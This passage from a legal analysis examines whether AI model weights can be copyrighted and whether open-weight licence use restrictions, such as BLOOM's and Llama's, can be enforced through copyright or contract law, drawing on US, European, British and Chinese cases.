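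Henderson and Lemley also argue that weights are functional. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", even if someone has written it down. Copyright in a recipe book, for example, does not cover the method of baking the bread. Courts have used this rule to let companies copy the parts of a program that another program needs to work with it. On this view, a weight is entirely functional because it exists only to be multiplied by other numbers and conveys nothing to a reader. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) also treats function as a harder obstacle than authorship, arguing that each weight is a simple instruction that can be expressed only as a number.

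That argument seems to rule out copyright in compiled programs too, since they are also strings of numbers that people cannot read and exist only to make a machine do something. Yet in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) a federal appeals court held that copyright protects them. Henderson and Lemley also acknowledge that in most of the cases about function, the defendant had copied an interface and written the rest of the program itself, whereas someone who downloads a model copies the whole file. They answer that a compiled program is a translation of text that a person wrote, and there is no such text behind the weights. So the argument from function partly depends on the argument from authorship.

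This is not settled law. The article says only "likely", and no judge has tested its reasoning on weights. It cites scholars who see similar problems under Canadian and European law. The 2026 paper on model cards cites Henderson and Lemley on this point and adds little independent support. Lemley has represented AI developers in copyright suits, including *Kadrey v. Meta*, but argues here that developers own less than they claim, so his past clients do not obviously explain his view.

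### The case for protection

A developer's best precedent for claiming copyright in model weights may be *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), which concerned a photograph of Oscar Wilde. A company that had sold copies of the portrait argued that a camera merely records what is in front of it. The Supreme Court held that the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, was an author because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Sarony left the darkness of each grain of silver on the plate to light and chemistry, just as a developer leaves the value of each weight to a training program.

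Developers decide which texts to include in training, how often to repeat the better ones, how to build the network and what behaviour to reward. They look at the results, revise these choices and train again. Two teams with the same budget will produce models that differ in ways users notice. Copyright requires only a little creativity, and these choices arguably involve more than a holiday snapshot does. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) calls it "still an open question" whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters makes someone the author of the weights.

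A weakness of the comparison with photography is that the particular numbers in a weights file, which are what people copy, depend a good deal on chance. If a team trains a model twice, changing only the random starting numbers, the two files will have almost entirely different contents, but the models will behave in much the same way. Sarony's choices are visible in the portrait, but the team's are visible mainly in what the model does, and section 102(b) does not protect what a program does.

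The same fact also gives the developer a good reply to the claim that weights can be expressed in only one way. Courts refuse to protect expression when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, because protecting the expression would then prevent others from using the idea. An enormous number of different sets of weights would do roughly the same job, so giving Meta rights in one set would not stop anyone from training another. However, this reply does not show that the weights have an author.

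A court might overlook the lack of a human author. The legal scholar Blaszczyk argues that copyright "has never cared much for human authors" and suggests that extending it to machine-made works might mainly benefit corporations. Judges who saw a company spend heavily on a model and a rival quickly copy it would feel some pressure to recognize the company's engineers as authors.

#### Weights as a computer program

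The Copyright Act defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions to be used "directly or indirectly in a computer in order to bring about a certain result". The word "indirectly" helps developers argue that weights qualify, since weights do nothing until other software loads them.

The strongest judicial support for treating weights as a computer program comes from British patent law. Patent law excludes programs "as such", so Emotional Perception AI, a company that wanted to patent a recommendation system built on a neural network, argued that the network was not a program. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and Mondaq's *Emotional Perception* reports that Lord Justice Birss held the network's weights and biases to be a computer program. In February 2026 the Supreme Court defined a program similarly, though it changed the wider test for software patents. According to its press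 summary of *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*, a program is a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data, and a neural network fits that description.

This patent ruling would not bind an American court, and it settles only whether a network is a program. A program still needs an author to qualify for copyright. The patent dispute did not address authorship, because the patent exclusion applies to a program regardless of who or what wrote it.

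Developers commonly release weights under software licences, but attaching a copyright licence to something does not create a copyright in it. Of the 500 models surveyed in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 223 carried Apache 2.0 and 63 carried MIT. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposed standard for releasing models, argues that using software licences for weights is a mistake because weights are data, and recommends a data licence instead.

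#### Weights as a compilation

Someone who gathers existing material can own a copyright in its selection and arrangement without owning the material. The leading case is *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), in which one publisher had copied listings from another's telephone directory. The Supreme Court held that listing every subscriber in alphabetical order lacked even the "modicum of creativity" that copyright requires, and that hard work and expense do not make up for missing creativity. Meta therefore cannot claim copyright in Llama on the basis of how much it spent on training.

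Applied to AI, the theory is that the developer selected the training data creatively and the weights embody that selection. Henderson and Lemley doubt both steps. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and filter it automatically for quality. Scraping everything available on the internet is hardly a creative selection. Henderson and Lemley accept that deliberate, individual filtering decisions might earn some protection. BigScience would have a better case than most, because its volunteers picked many of BLOOM's sources by hand, language by language.

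But a copyright in the selection of texts protects only that selection. Someone who copies BLOOM's weights does not get a list of the sources or the texts in order. The weights would count as an adaptation of the collection only if they were "substantially similar" to it, and a file of decimal numbers does not resemble a collection of multilingual texts in any ordinary sense. The influence of any one text on the weights also varies widely, and later training can erase it entirely. The compilation argument therefore probably gives BigScience rights in its dataset but not in its model.

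#### Code and planted text

Developers usually publish ordinary software along with the weights, and Henderson and Lemley consider this software the part of the release most likely to be protected by copyright. A developer could argue that anyone who runs the model in breach of the licence is also infringing the copyright in that software. Users can easily avoid this by loading the weights with one of many other programs. If a developer made its files work only with its own program, someone would probably write a compatible one. *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that copying parts of a programming interface was fair use, would help them do so.

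Henderson and Lemley also describe a trick that they call technically dubious and do not expect anyone to try. A developer could write its own text, train the model until it memorised that text, and then claim that every copy of the weights contains a copy of the text. Even if this worked, a user might be able to remove the text by training the model further, and a judge might not be persuaded by a claim based on text planted only to support a lawsuit.

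#### How far a copyright would reach

If one of these arguments succeeded, the protection would probably be what lawyers call thin, meaning that it would cover only nearly exact copying. That would be enough for many purposes, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model or uploads it to a download site copies every number in it.

Thin protection would help much less against distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. BLOOM's licence counts such a model as a derivative, but the new model may share none of the original's weights, so a copyright in those weights would not obviously cover it. Fine-tuned or compressed models fall in between, since most of their weights may have changed slightly.

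### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU's Software Directive protects a program if it is "the author's own intellectual creation", and the Court of Justice of the European Union looks for free and creative choices by a person. This raises the same issue as in American law. Kluwer Copyright Blog says a person's high-level control of the training might be enough for authorship, but calls this debatable because the result is often unpredictable and impossible to interpret.

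EU law also has a database right, which the United States lacks. It gives 15 years of protection to whoever invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database, and it requires no creativity. Model weights seem to fit this right poorly because the law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually. An entry in a telephone directory is useful without the rest of the directory, but a single weight is meaningless without the others. The Court of Justice also held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing data, that only money spent on finding and collecting existing data counts, not money spent on creating data. Because training creates the weights, its cost would not seem to count. The right may well cover the training dataset, but most developers do not release that. Only people and companies based in the EU can hold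 the right, so Mistral could claim it and Meta's American parent company could not.

British law looks more promising for developers, but it is too unsettled to be a wise basis for a licensor's enforcement plan. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works that have no human author for 50 years. It treats the person "by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work are undertaken" as the author, which describes a company running a training program fairly well. But a literary work must also be original, and British courts now define originality, as EU law does, by an author's creative choices. A work without a human author seems unlikely to pass that test, and judges have not resolved the conflict. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation that included the option of abolishing this protection.

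Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise copyright in work made with AI. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected a picture a man had made with Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, because he had chosen the prompts and settings and refined the result. A developer that adjusted its data and settings over many training runs could make a similar argument for copyright in the weights.

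In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court dealt with a copied model under unfair competition law rather than copyright law. It ruled for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, against the company behind a rival photo app. Both apps could turn a photograph into a cartoon, and the court found that the rival had taken the structure and parameters of Douyin's model. Such a ruling helps a developer whose competitor has taken its work, but it would be much less useful to a developer that had published its weights for anyone to download and now objected to a police force using them for surveillance.

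### Whether weights contain copies of the training works

More than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Several court rulings in such cases discuss weights at length. They concern whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on, which bears on whether the developer has infringed other people's copyrights. Whether the developer has its own copyright in the weights is a separate question.

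In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a picture agency sued the company behind Stable Diffusion in London. The model had been trained abroad, so Getty argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that had been brought into Britain. Getty claimed that creating the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain. It did not claim that the model stored any of its pictures, as Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. In November 2025 the High Court of England and Wales rejected Getty's argument. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that something cannot be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy, and described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Getty obtained permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's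 appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

A court in Munich reached the opposite result the same month. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs that ChatGPT could repeat almost word for word. The court held that a model that has memorised lyrics in this way contains a reproduction of them. By the end of July 2026 it had also ruled for GEMA against Suno, a music-generation company. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the picture or the song.

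According to The Freelance, the Munich ruling directly contradicted the *Getty* ruling. The disagreement may be smaller, because nobody claimed before the London judge that Getty's pictures could be recovered from the model, while the Munich judges had evidence that the songs could be. Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will also consider whether a work can be recovered, and will treat a model as containing a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract.

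None of these outcomes would give the developer a copyright. If a model contains a song, the rights in that copy belong to the songwriter, who could enforce them against the developer and perhaps against anyone who downloads the model. If it contains no songs, the developer avoids one kind of liability but still has to show that its own staff created something original. A win for the songwriters could weaken the developer's claim to copyright, because section 103(a) of the US Copyright Act denies protection to any part of a work that uses someone else's copyrighted material unlawfully. A developer would invite that objection by calling its weights a compilation or adaptation of the training data.

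### What developers argue as defendants

Stability argued that its model held no copies of pictures, "only learned parameters", in the words of TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. OpenAI told a federal court in New York that its model's reproductions of newspaper articles were "highly anomalous" and resulted from a bug. In 2023, Meta persuaded a California judge to dismiss a claim that the Llama models were themselves adaptations of the plaintiffs' books.

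A developer can say without contradiction that its model contains nobody else's work and that its engineers authored what it does contain, so it could still claim copyright in the weights. But the developer would have to emphasize different things as a defendant and as a licensor. A defendant benefits from describing weights as statistical patterns that a machine extracted from text, and under *Feist* nobody owns a fact about how often one word follows another. To license the same weights under copyright, the developer would need to describe them as the product of its engineers' creative judgment.

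The compilation theory contradicts the usual defence because it depends on the training data surviving in the weights in some recognisable form. Henderson and Lemley therefore think developers are unlikely to argue it. A company with a few licence violations to pursue and billions of dollars at stake in other suits has an obvious reason not to make the argument.

Merely bringing the claim could also harm the developer, because a defendant accused of copying the weights would be entitled to ask which texts the developer selected, who selected them and where they came from. BigScience has published much of that information about BLOOM, but most commercial developers have tried hard to keep such information from the authors who are suing them.

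## Is breaking a use restriction a copyright infringement?

If a court decided that copyright covers model weights, the developer would control who may copy, adapt and distribute them. But BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to predict that a person will commit a crime, and making a prediction is not copying, adapting or distributing. American courts would probably treat a forbidden prediction as a breach of contract at most. The developer would have a better copyright claim if the user had also adapted the weights, given them to someone else, or kept running them after losing the licence.

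### Conditions and covenants

A copyright owner who grants a licence ordinarily gives up the right to sue the licensee for infringement and can sue only for breach of contract. The owner can still sue for infringement over acts the licence never permitted. Courts therefore distinguish a condition, which limits the permission, from a covenant, which is only a promise. A novelist's limit on how many paperbacks a publisher may print is a condition, so printing more would be infringement. If the publisher also promises quarterly sales figures and sends them late, it has broken a covenant, but the books are still lawful copies.

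Contract damages normally cover only the owner's actual loss. Copyright law adds the statutory damages and injunctions that the BusyBox plaintiffs relied on, and it applies to people who never agreed to the licence.

In March 1996 Microsoft agreed to pay Sun Microsystems $3.75 million a year for the right to modify and distribute Java, Sun's programming language, which was designed to work on any operating system. The contract required Microsoft to keep its versions compatible with Sun's. Sun later sued, complaining that Microsoft was distributing a "polluted" Java that worked fully only on Windows, and won a preliminary injunction. In *Sun Microsystems v. Microsoft Corp* (1999), the Ninth Circuit agreed that Microsoft had probably broken the agreement but set the injunction aside because Sun first had to show that the compatibility terms limited the scope of the licence.

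In *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp.* (N.D. Cal. 2000), Sun failed to show that its compatibility terms were conditions of Microsoft's licence. Judge Ronald Whyte noted that the clauses granting permission did not mention compatibility. A separate licence for the Java logo applied only to products that had passed Sun's tests, so the two companies evidently knew how to write a condition. The contract also gave Microsoft 30 days to fix a breach before Sun could claim damages, which would have meant little if Sun could sue for infringement at once. Sun lost on this point even though its terms governed how Microsoft adapted and distributed the code, and copyright reserves both of those rights to the owner.

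Robert Jacobsen's licence was better worded. He led the volunteers who wrote DecoderPro, a free program for configuring the chips in model trains. Matthew Katzer's company put parts of it into a competing product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes, all of which the licence required. The trial judge thought the licence was so broad that Jacobsen could claim only breach of contract.

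In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit disagreed with the lower court. The licence let people modify and distribute the program "provided that" they met its requirements, and in California contracts that phrase usually creates a condition. Katzer argued that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because the program was free. The judges replied that the notices required by the licence led users back to the project, where some of them might help improve it. They added that such terms might be meaningless without injunctions, because the losses would be so hard to calculate.

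BigCode's licence seems well drafted by this standard because it makes compliance with its use restrictions "a condition to the grants". BLOOM's licence grants permission "subject to" its terms, and Judge Whyte treated that phrase as conditional where it appeared elsewhere in the Java contract. Meta's position is less clear because its bans are in a separate policy that the licence incorporates.

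### The link to an exclusive right

After 2010, careful drafting was not enough to make breaking a use restriction a copyright infringement. Blizzard Entertainment's online game World of Warcraft had ten million subscribers, and its terms of use banned bots, programs that play automatically. Michael Donnelly wrote a bot called Glider, and his company, MDY, sold 120,000 licences for it. A trial court held MDY liable for helping players infringe Blizzard's copyright, among other things, and entered a judgment of $6.5 million.

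A computer copies a game into its memory to run it. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), Blizzard argued that players who used bots lost their rights under the licence, so these copies infringed copyright (Reed Smith, 2010). The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because nothing in the terms made the licence depend on playing without bots, and Delaware law, which governed the contract, favours reading ambiguous terms as covenants.

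They also held that there must be a "nexus", or link, between the condition and one of the owner's exclusive rights. In an example they borrowed from an earlier case, a licence lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids reading the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies infringes copyright, but making one copy and reading to the end only breaks a contract, because copyright doesn't reserve reading to the author. Blizzard's ban on adapting the game had this link, but its ban on disrupting other people's play did not. The ban on bots also lacked it, because Glider neither altered nor copied the game.

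The judges worried that Blizzard's argument would let software owners "designate any disfavored conduct during software use as copyright infringement". Developers who release models under use-restriction licences are trying to do much the same. Meta's ban on using its models for warfare and BLOOM's ban on using it to predict crime restrict what people do with a running model, as Blizzard's ban on bots restricted what players did with a running game.

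Blizzard kept part of its victory because the court held MDY liable under a separate law against bypassing access controls. Glider had evaded Warden, software that blocked cheats from connecting to Blizzard's servers. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without connecting to the developer's servers, so there is usually nothing similar to bypass.

The *MDY* ruling binds federal trial courts in California and the other western states. This matters for Llama because Meta's licence specifies California law and courts. Judges elsewhere can decide whether to follow *MDY*.

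### Why the GPL passes the test

The GPL's duty to supply source code meets both requirements. The license uses the phrase that helped Jacobsen, permitting distribution of binaries "provided that" the distributor also supplies the source. The duty is also linked to an exclusive right, since it arises only when a company distributes the program.

Princeton CITP's *Ninth Circuit Ruling in MDY v. Blizzard* includes the concern that a court might now treat the GPL's source-code duty as a mere covenant, making the GPL ineffective. That seems unlikely, because the duty passes the test that the ban on bots failed. The Ninth Circuit also still takes licence limits seriously. Oracle required customers to hold a support contract for each server on which they used its software patches. In 2020 the court revived Oracle's infringement suit because the trial judge had not considered whether the alleged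 infringer exceeded the licence, according to IP Update's *Liability for Copyright Infringement Attaches if Conduct Exceeds Scope of License* (2020).

### How European courts have classified GPL breaches

European courts have also allowed infringement claims for GPL breaches. Harald Welte, who led the development of a firewall that is part of Linux, took action against the German arm of Sitecom, a maker of networking equipment. The company's website offered router software containing his code without the GPL text or the source code. In *Harald Welte vs. S... Deutschland GmbH* (2004), the District Court of Munich I upheld an injunction that barred the company from distributing the software unless it met the licence's terms. WilmerHale's *Second Injunction Enforcing GPL Issued in Germany* reports that a German court issued another injunction in 2005.

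German law lets an author divide the right to distribute a work only by established, separate forms of use, such as hardback and paperback editions. The GPL's duties did not define such a form, so the Munich judges would not treat them as limits on the right itself. They accepted instead that the company's permission ended automatically when it broke the licence.

They were somewhat hesitant because a buyer needs to know that the seller had the right to sell. They wrote that "not each and every violation of some code of conduct" should end a distributor's rights. They accepted the GPL partly because customers keep their own licences and a violator can regain its rights by complying. A German court might be more reluctant to end a licence when someone has used a model to harass a neighbour. But the developer could reply that other users would keep their rights, and that anyone can get the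 weights and a licence directly from the developer.

The French courts took much longer to allow an infringement claim. Entr'Ouvert, a cooperative, wrote LASSO, a program that lets people sign in to several websites with one login. It offered LASSO free under the GPL, or for a fee to customers who could not accept the GPL's terms. The telecoms company Orange built LASSO into a platform it sold to the French state for a public services website, and did not supply LASSO's source code. Entr'Ouvert sued in 2011.

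A Paris court dismissed Entr'Ouvert's infringement claim in 2019, holding that the complaint was really about a breach of contract. On appeal in 2021, Entr'Ouvert won only €150,000 for "parasitism", or profiting from another company's work without paying. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2022), then allowed the infringement claim to go ahead. It relied on a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union that breaking a software licence term about the owner's intellectual property rights infringes those rights. The owner must therefore have the remedies that EU law requires, and French contract law didn't offer all of them. For example, it didn't let the owner have the disputed goods seized as evidence.

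Entr'Ouvert won its case against Orange in the Cour d'appel de Paris (*Entre'Ouvert vs ORANGE*, 2024). Orange argued that it had not distributed LASSO because the public only used it through a website. The judges rejected this argument because Orange had sold and delivered the platform to the state. They awarded €500,000 in compensation, €150,000 for moral harm, €150,000 of Orange's profits and €60,000 for legal costs (DLA Piper, 2024). The earlier €150,000 award also stood. Entr'Ouvert had asked for €4 million in damages.

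The judges based the compensation largely on the fee Orange should have paid, and they had Entr'Ouvert's old price quotations as a guide. BigScience would have no such figures because it gives BLOOM away. Interoperable Europe's *Entre'Ouvert v/s Orange, or David v/s Goliath* (2024), a commentary on the European Commission's website, criticises the court for suggesting that Orange should have given away the whole product, but agrees that Orange infringed. Orange had merged LASSO into its own software and licensed the result on its own terms.

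Welte and Entr'Ouvert both sued over how someone had shared their code, so their victories do not show that a European court would treat a banned use as infringement. The Court of Justice's formula also covers only terms about the owner's intellectual property rights. A developer would still have an argument in Europe that *MDY* makes difficult in the western United States. The EU's Software Directive says that loading or running a program needs the owner's permission if it involves making a copy. Someone who acquired the program lawfully may run it for its intended purpose without that permission, but only in the absence of "specific contractual provisions". If weights count as a program, a developer could argue that a use restriction is such a provision.

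### One firm, act by act

Suppose an American firm downloads BLOOM and fine-tunes it on old police files. It sells police forces access through an API, which lets their software send a person's messages to the firm's servers and get back a prediction of whether that person will commit a crime. Later, the firm gives its tuned weights to a business partner without including BLOOM's use restrictions.

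| Act | Exclusive right touched | Licence term engaged | Likely claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading the weights | Copying | The permission to copy | None |
| Loading them into memory to predict crimes | Copying, though only into memory | The ban on predicting crimes | Breach of contract; infringement if the licence has ended and no defence applies |
| Fine-tuning them on police files | Copying and adapting | The same ban, which also covers adapted versions | Breach of contract; an arguable infringement claim |
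| Selling predictions through an API | Copying onto the firm's servers, but no distribution | The same ban, and the duty to bind users to it | Breach of contract |
| Giving the tuned weights to a partner | Copying and distributing an adapted version | The duty to pass on the use restrictions | Infringement |

The harm comes from selling the predictions, and BigScience would have a weak copyright claim over those sales because the police receive only text, not a copy of the weights. BLOOM's licence counts this kind of access as distribution, but a licensor can't enlarge its rights under the Copyright Act by defining a word broadly. The firm does copy the weights to each new server, so BigScience could argue that it permitted no copying for this purpose. But the licence bans uses, and a court might see this as the same argument about memory copies that *MDY* rejected.

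BigScience would have a stronger argument about the fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning creates an altered copy of the weights, and adapting a work is an exclusive right. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit cited a case about a hotel that had a licence to perform songs in public, but not alongside visual representations. The hotel infringed copyright by staging them with scenes from the films. The term it broke concerned how the music was presented, but public performance is itself a right reserved to the copyright owner. BigScience could argue that it likewise permitted adaptation, but not for predicting crime.

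The firm would answer that BLOOM's license bans certain uses, and that training a model does not yet involve making a prediction about anyone. It could also avoid the issue by training an adapter, a small separate file of adjustments that a computer applies to the original weights when it runs the model. The adapter contains none of BLOOM's weights, so it's less clear that it is an adaptation under copyright law.

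Giving away the tuned weights without the restrictions most resembles what the BusyBox defendants did, because the firm would be distributing an adapted copy without meeting the license's conditions for doing so. If the firm did include the restrictions, BigScience would lose this claim and have only the weaker ones, even if the partner also planned to sell predictions to the police.

### If misuse ends the licence

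A developer can try to avoid the distinction between use and copying by arguing that misuse ends the licence. A firm running the model has to load the weights into memory each time it starts a server, so once its licence ends, each load makes an unlicensed copy, whatever it then does with the model. This argument works only if copies in memory count as copies under copyright law and the firm has lost its licence.

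*MAI v. Peak* (1993) supports the first point. When Peak's technicians switched on an MAI computer to repair it, the machine loaded MAI's operating system into memory. MAI had licensed the software to its customers but not to Peak. The Ninth Circuit held that loading the software made a copy and that Peak had infringed. Congress later exempted repairs but left the wider rule alone. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that storing data for about a second was too brief to count as making a copy. Model weights usually stay in a server's memory for hours or weeks, so that exception would seldom apply.

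Whether a breach ends the user's rights depends on the licence. The GPL ends a violator's rights automatically. Meta's licence lets Meta terminate the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the model. BLOOM's licence grants irrevocable permission, so BigScience would have to argue that the breach was serious enough to cancel the whole agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed such a breach as one route to an infringement claim.

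Blizzard made a version of this argument and lost. A licence that ended automatically whenever someone used a model for a banned purpose would give the developer the power that the *MDY* judges refused to give Blizzard. A developer that first terminated the licence in writing, then sued over copies made afterwards, would have a better case, because it could argue that the firm had no licence when it made those copies. *MDY* did not decide whether that argument works. A judge might accept it, or might think that a termination letter should not turn a breach of contract into an infringement.

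The same ruling suggests that making some copies in memory could infringe copyright. In a footnote, the court says that a licensee who stops paying but keeps using the work "arguably" infringes copyright, because payment is closely tied to any commercial licence. This may make Meta's commercial terms easier to enforce than its safety terms. A company above Meta's user threshold has no licence until Meta grants one, so Meta could object to any copy the company makes of the model.

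#### Section 117 and ownership of the copy

Even a firm that has lost its licence might be allowed to run the model. Section 117 of the Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy of a computer program make another copy as "an essential step" in using it. The owner of a copy is often not the copyright owner, as when someone buys a paperback novel.

The Ninth Circuit treats a software user as a licensee, rather than an owner of the copy, if the copyright owner says it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfers and imposes notable restrictions on use. World of Warcraft players met this test, and could pass on the game only with its original packaging and after deleting their own copies. They could not sell their accounts. Llama and BLOOM come with licences and notable restrictions on use, but anyone may give copies to anyone else as long as the terms go with them. That hardly seems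 a significant restriction on transfer, so a court could decide that the firm owns its copy of the weights and may keep loading them.

A developer claiming copyright in weights has good reason to call them a program, but doing so would make this defence available, because section 117 applies only to programs. Calling them a compilation of data would avoid section 117 but require the weaker theory of why copyright covers them.

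Section 117 might even protect fine-tuning. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), the appeals court for New York let a company fix and extend custom programs after falling out with the programmer who had written them. It counted these changes as essential steps in using the programs. The company had paid the programmer a great deal for software written for its own business, so a firm that downloaded a free model would have a weaker case. Section 117 also does not let anyone give an adapted program to others without the copyright owner's permission.

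#### Fair use and copyright misuse

A fair use defense would probably not help the firm selling crime predictions much. The firm copied the whole model and used it commercially to process text, which is what language models are designed to do. It could argue that the developer lost no sales because the model was free, but Judge Scheindlin was dismissive of a similar argument about BusyBox in the order she later vacated. However, the Supreme Court counted the functional nature of the copied code in favor of fair use in *Google v. Oracle*, and model weights are at least as functional.

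A researcher who removed a model's safety measures to test how easily others could do so would have a much better claim to fair use, even though Llama's policy bans removing them. Henderson and Lemley worry that such terms discourage good-faith research. If fair use worked as it should, it would protect these researchers, whom developers have the least reason to stop.

Copyright misuse is a greater danger to the developer. This defence applies when owners use a copyright to control something the law does not give them, and a successful defendant can stop the owner from enforcing the copyright until the misuse ends. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company's standard licence barred customers from writing competing programs for 99 years. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the company's copyright, even against defendants who had not agreed to that term. The Ninth Circuit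 accepted the defence in 1997, and Fenwick's *The Wrong Way Copyright Misuse Weakens Infringement Claims* expected that decision to limit how software owners control their customers and competitors. The judges in *MDY* did not need to decide whether Blizzard had misused its copyright.

Courts have mostly used the copyright misuse doctrine to protect competition. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit rejected a misuse defence against Apple, which required customers to run its operating system only on Apple computers, because rivals remained free to write their own. A ban on designing weapons is unlikely to count as misuse because it does not shield the developer from competition, but a ban on building rival models might. TechTarget describes Llama's licence as prohibiting the training of competing models, though Meta has relaxed this in newer versions. A weapons maker sued for infringement could cite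 such a clause as misuse to block the suit, even if the suit had nothing to do with competition. A developer that wants to enforce its safety terms should therefore keep terms against competitors out of the same licence.

### Vague terms

It is usually easy to tell whether a company has supplied source code as the GPL requires, but many use restrictions are harder to apply. BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". A restaurant critic who used it to polish a bad review would arguably be disparaging the chef. The licence's ban on breaking any applicable law, read literally, covers minor regulatory breaches such as a late filing as well as serious crimes.

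If these terms are only covenants, their vagueness does little harm, because a developer would struggle to show any loss from the review. If they are conditions, the critic becomes an infringer who may owe statutory damages. Courts dislike conditions because people can lose their rights over small breaches, and under the Delaware rule that the court applied in *MDY*, judges read an ambiguous term as a covenant wherever possible. A developer that wants a court to treat its ban on weapons work as a condition would do better to state it precisely and keep it separate from broad rules about good behaviour.

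Some of the wording about passing on restrictions is also unclear. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the software lawyer Kyle Mitchell examines the duty to include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in later agreements. The licence doesn't specify who must be able to enforce them. It also tells a distributor to "require" its users to comply, without explaining whether this means getting their agreement, warning violators or suing them. Mitchell could argue it both ways.

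This uncertainty could weaken even the developer's best copyright claim, which is over sharing the weights. Suppose the firm had given its partner the tuned weights with a note asking it to respect BLOOM's restrictions. BigScience would argue that the firm had no permission to distribute the weights, because a request is not an enforceable provision. The firm would respond that it passed the restrictions on and that the licence didn't require it to get a signature.

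## Could a licensor sue for breach of contract instead?

A licensor suing for breach of contract would not have to prove that copyright protects model weights, register them, or show that a forbidden use infringes an exclusive right. People can promise almost anything lawful, including not to use a language model to predict crimes. Henderson and Lemley, who doubt that developers own much copyright in their models, call terms of use the "main hope for private enforcement".

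A contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who made it, so a developer suing for breach has to show that the defendant agreed to the terms. In the United States, even a defendant who did agree can argue that federal copyright law overrides the promise (preemption).

### Whether the user agreed

American courts generally enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them and did something that showed agreement. Meta requires people to give their details and accept the licence before they can download Llama from its official pages. A company whose engineer clicked "accept" would struggle to deny that it agreed to the licence, unless the engineer had no authority to accept for the company.

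Many other models are on an open page that names the licence near the top and keeps its text in a separate file. That resembles *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), in which people clicked a button to download a free program and would have seen a link to its terms only if they had scrolled further down. The federal appeals court for New York held that they had not agreed to the terms. A judge might be more willing to find that professional programmers had agreed, because they know that software usually comes with a licence. But programmers can download the files with one line of code, so they may never open the page.

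Meta tries to close this gap by treating "using or distributing any portion or element of the Llama Materials" as acceptance of its licence. The GPL similarly treats modifying or distributing the program as acceptance, which is reasonable because both require the copyright owner's permission. If copyright does not cover weights, people don't need permission to use them, so using them is poor evidence that they agreed to the licence.

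A defendant's own statements can be better evidence. Hancom, a Korean maker of office software, built a GPL program into its products without buying the commercial licence that the program's owner, Artifex, also offered. Hancom had told the public that it was using the program under the GPL, and in *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017) a federal judge in California let the contract claim proceed. Llama's licence requires products to display the words "Built with Llama", and a company that displays them will struggle to deny that it knew of the terms.

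A warning letter might also help a developer, but only to a limited extent. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the federal appeals court in New York held a company to terms of use because it kept coming back for more data after it knew them. A firm that has already downloaded a model has no reason to come back, so the same reasoning may not apply to it.

### People who got the weights from someone else

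Llama's licence allows redistribution, so Meta can't keep all the copies behind its own acceptance page. If a user uploads a copy, usually called a mirror, to another site without the licence, a surveillance company can download it without dealing with Meta.

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the American case most helpful to licensors, but it does not help them here. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer edition, whose licence allowed only non-commercial use, and put the listings on a website for profit. The federal appeals court in Chicago held him to the licence, which appeared on the screen whenever the program ran. But Judge Frank Easterbrook added that the licence would not affect someone who found a copy of the disc on the street, and a company that downloads a model from a mirror is in much the same position.

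Meta could sue the person who uploaded the files without the licence, if it could find that person, but winning would not bind anyone who had already downloaded a copy. It could also argue against the surveillance company that everyone in the industry knows Llama comes with terms, but knowing that terms exist does not amount to agreeing to them, and Meta gave the company nothing in return for any promise.

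Contract law offers one way to reach people who never agreed to the license. Altera, a maker of programmable chips, licensed its design software to customers for use only with Altera's own chips. A rival, Clear Logic, persuaded customers to send it files that the software had produced. Although Clear Logic had no contract with Altera, Altera could sue it for interfering with the customers' contracts. Llama's developer could likewise sue a weapons maker that paid a Llama licensee to run forbidden jobs for it. This wouldn't help against a weapons maker that found the model weights on a mirror site.

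BLOOM's requirement that each distributor bind the next recipient only partly solves the problem, because if one distributor fails to do so, later recipients are not bound by the contract. If a BusyBox distributor makes a similar mistake, the authors can still sue later distributors for copyright infringement.

### Preemption and the split between courts

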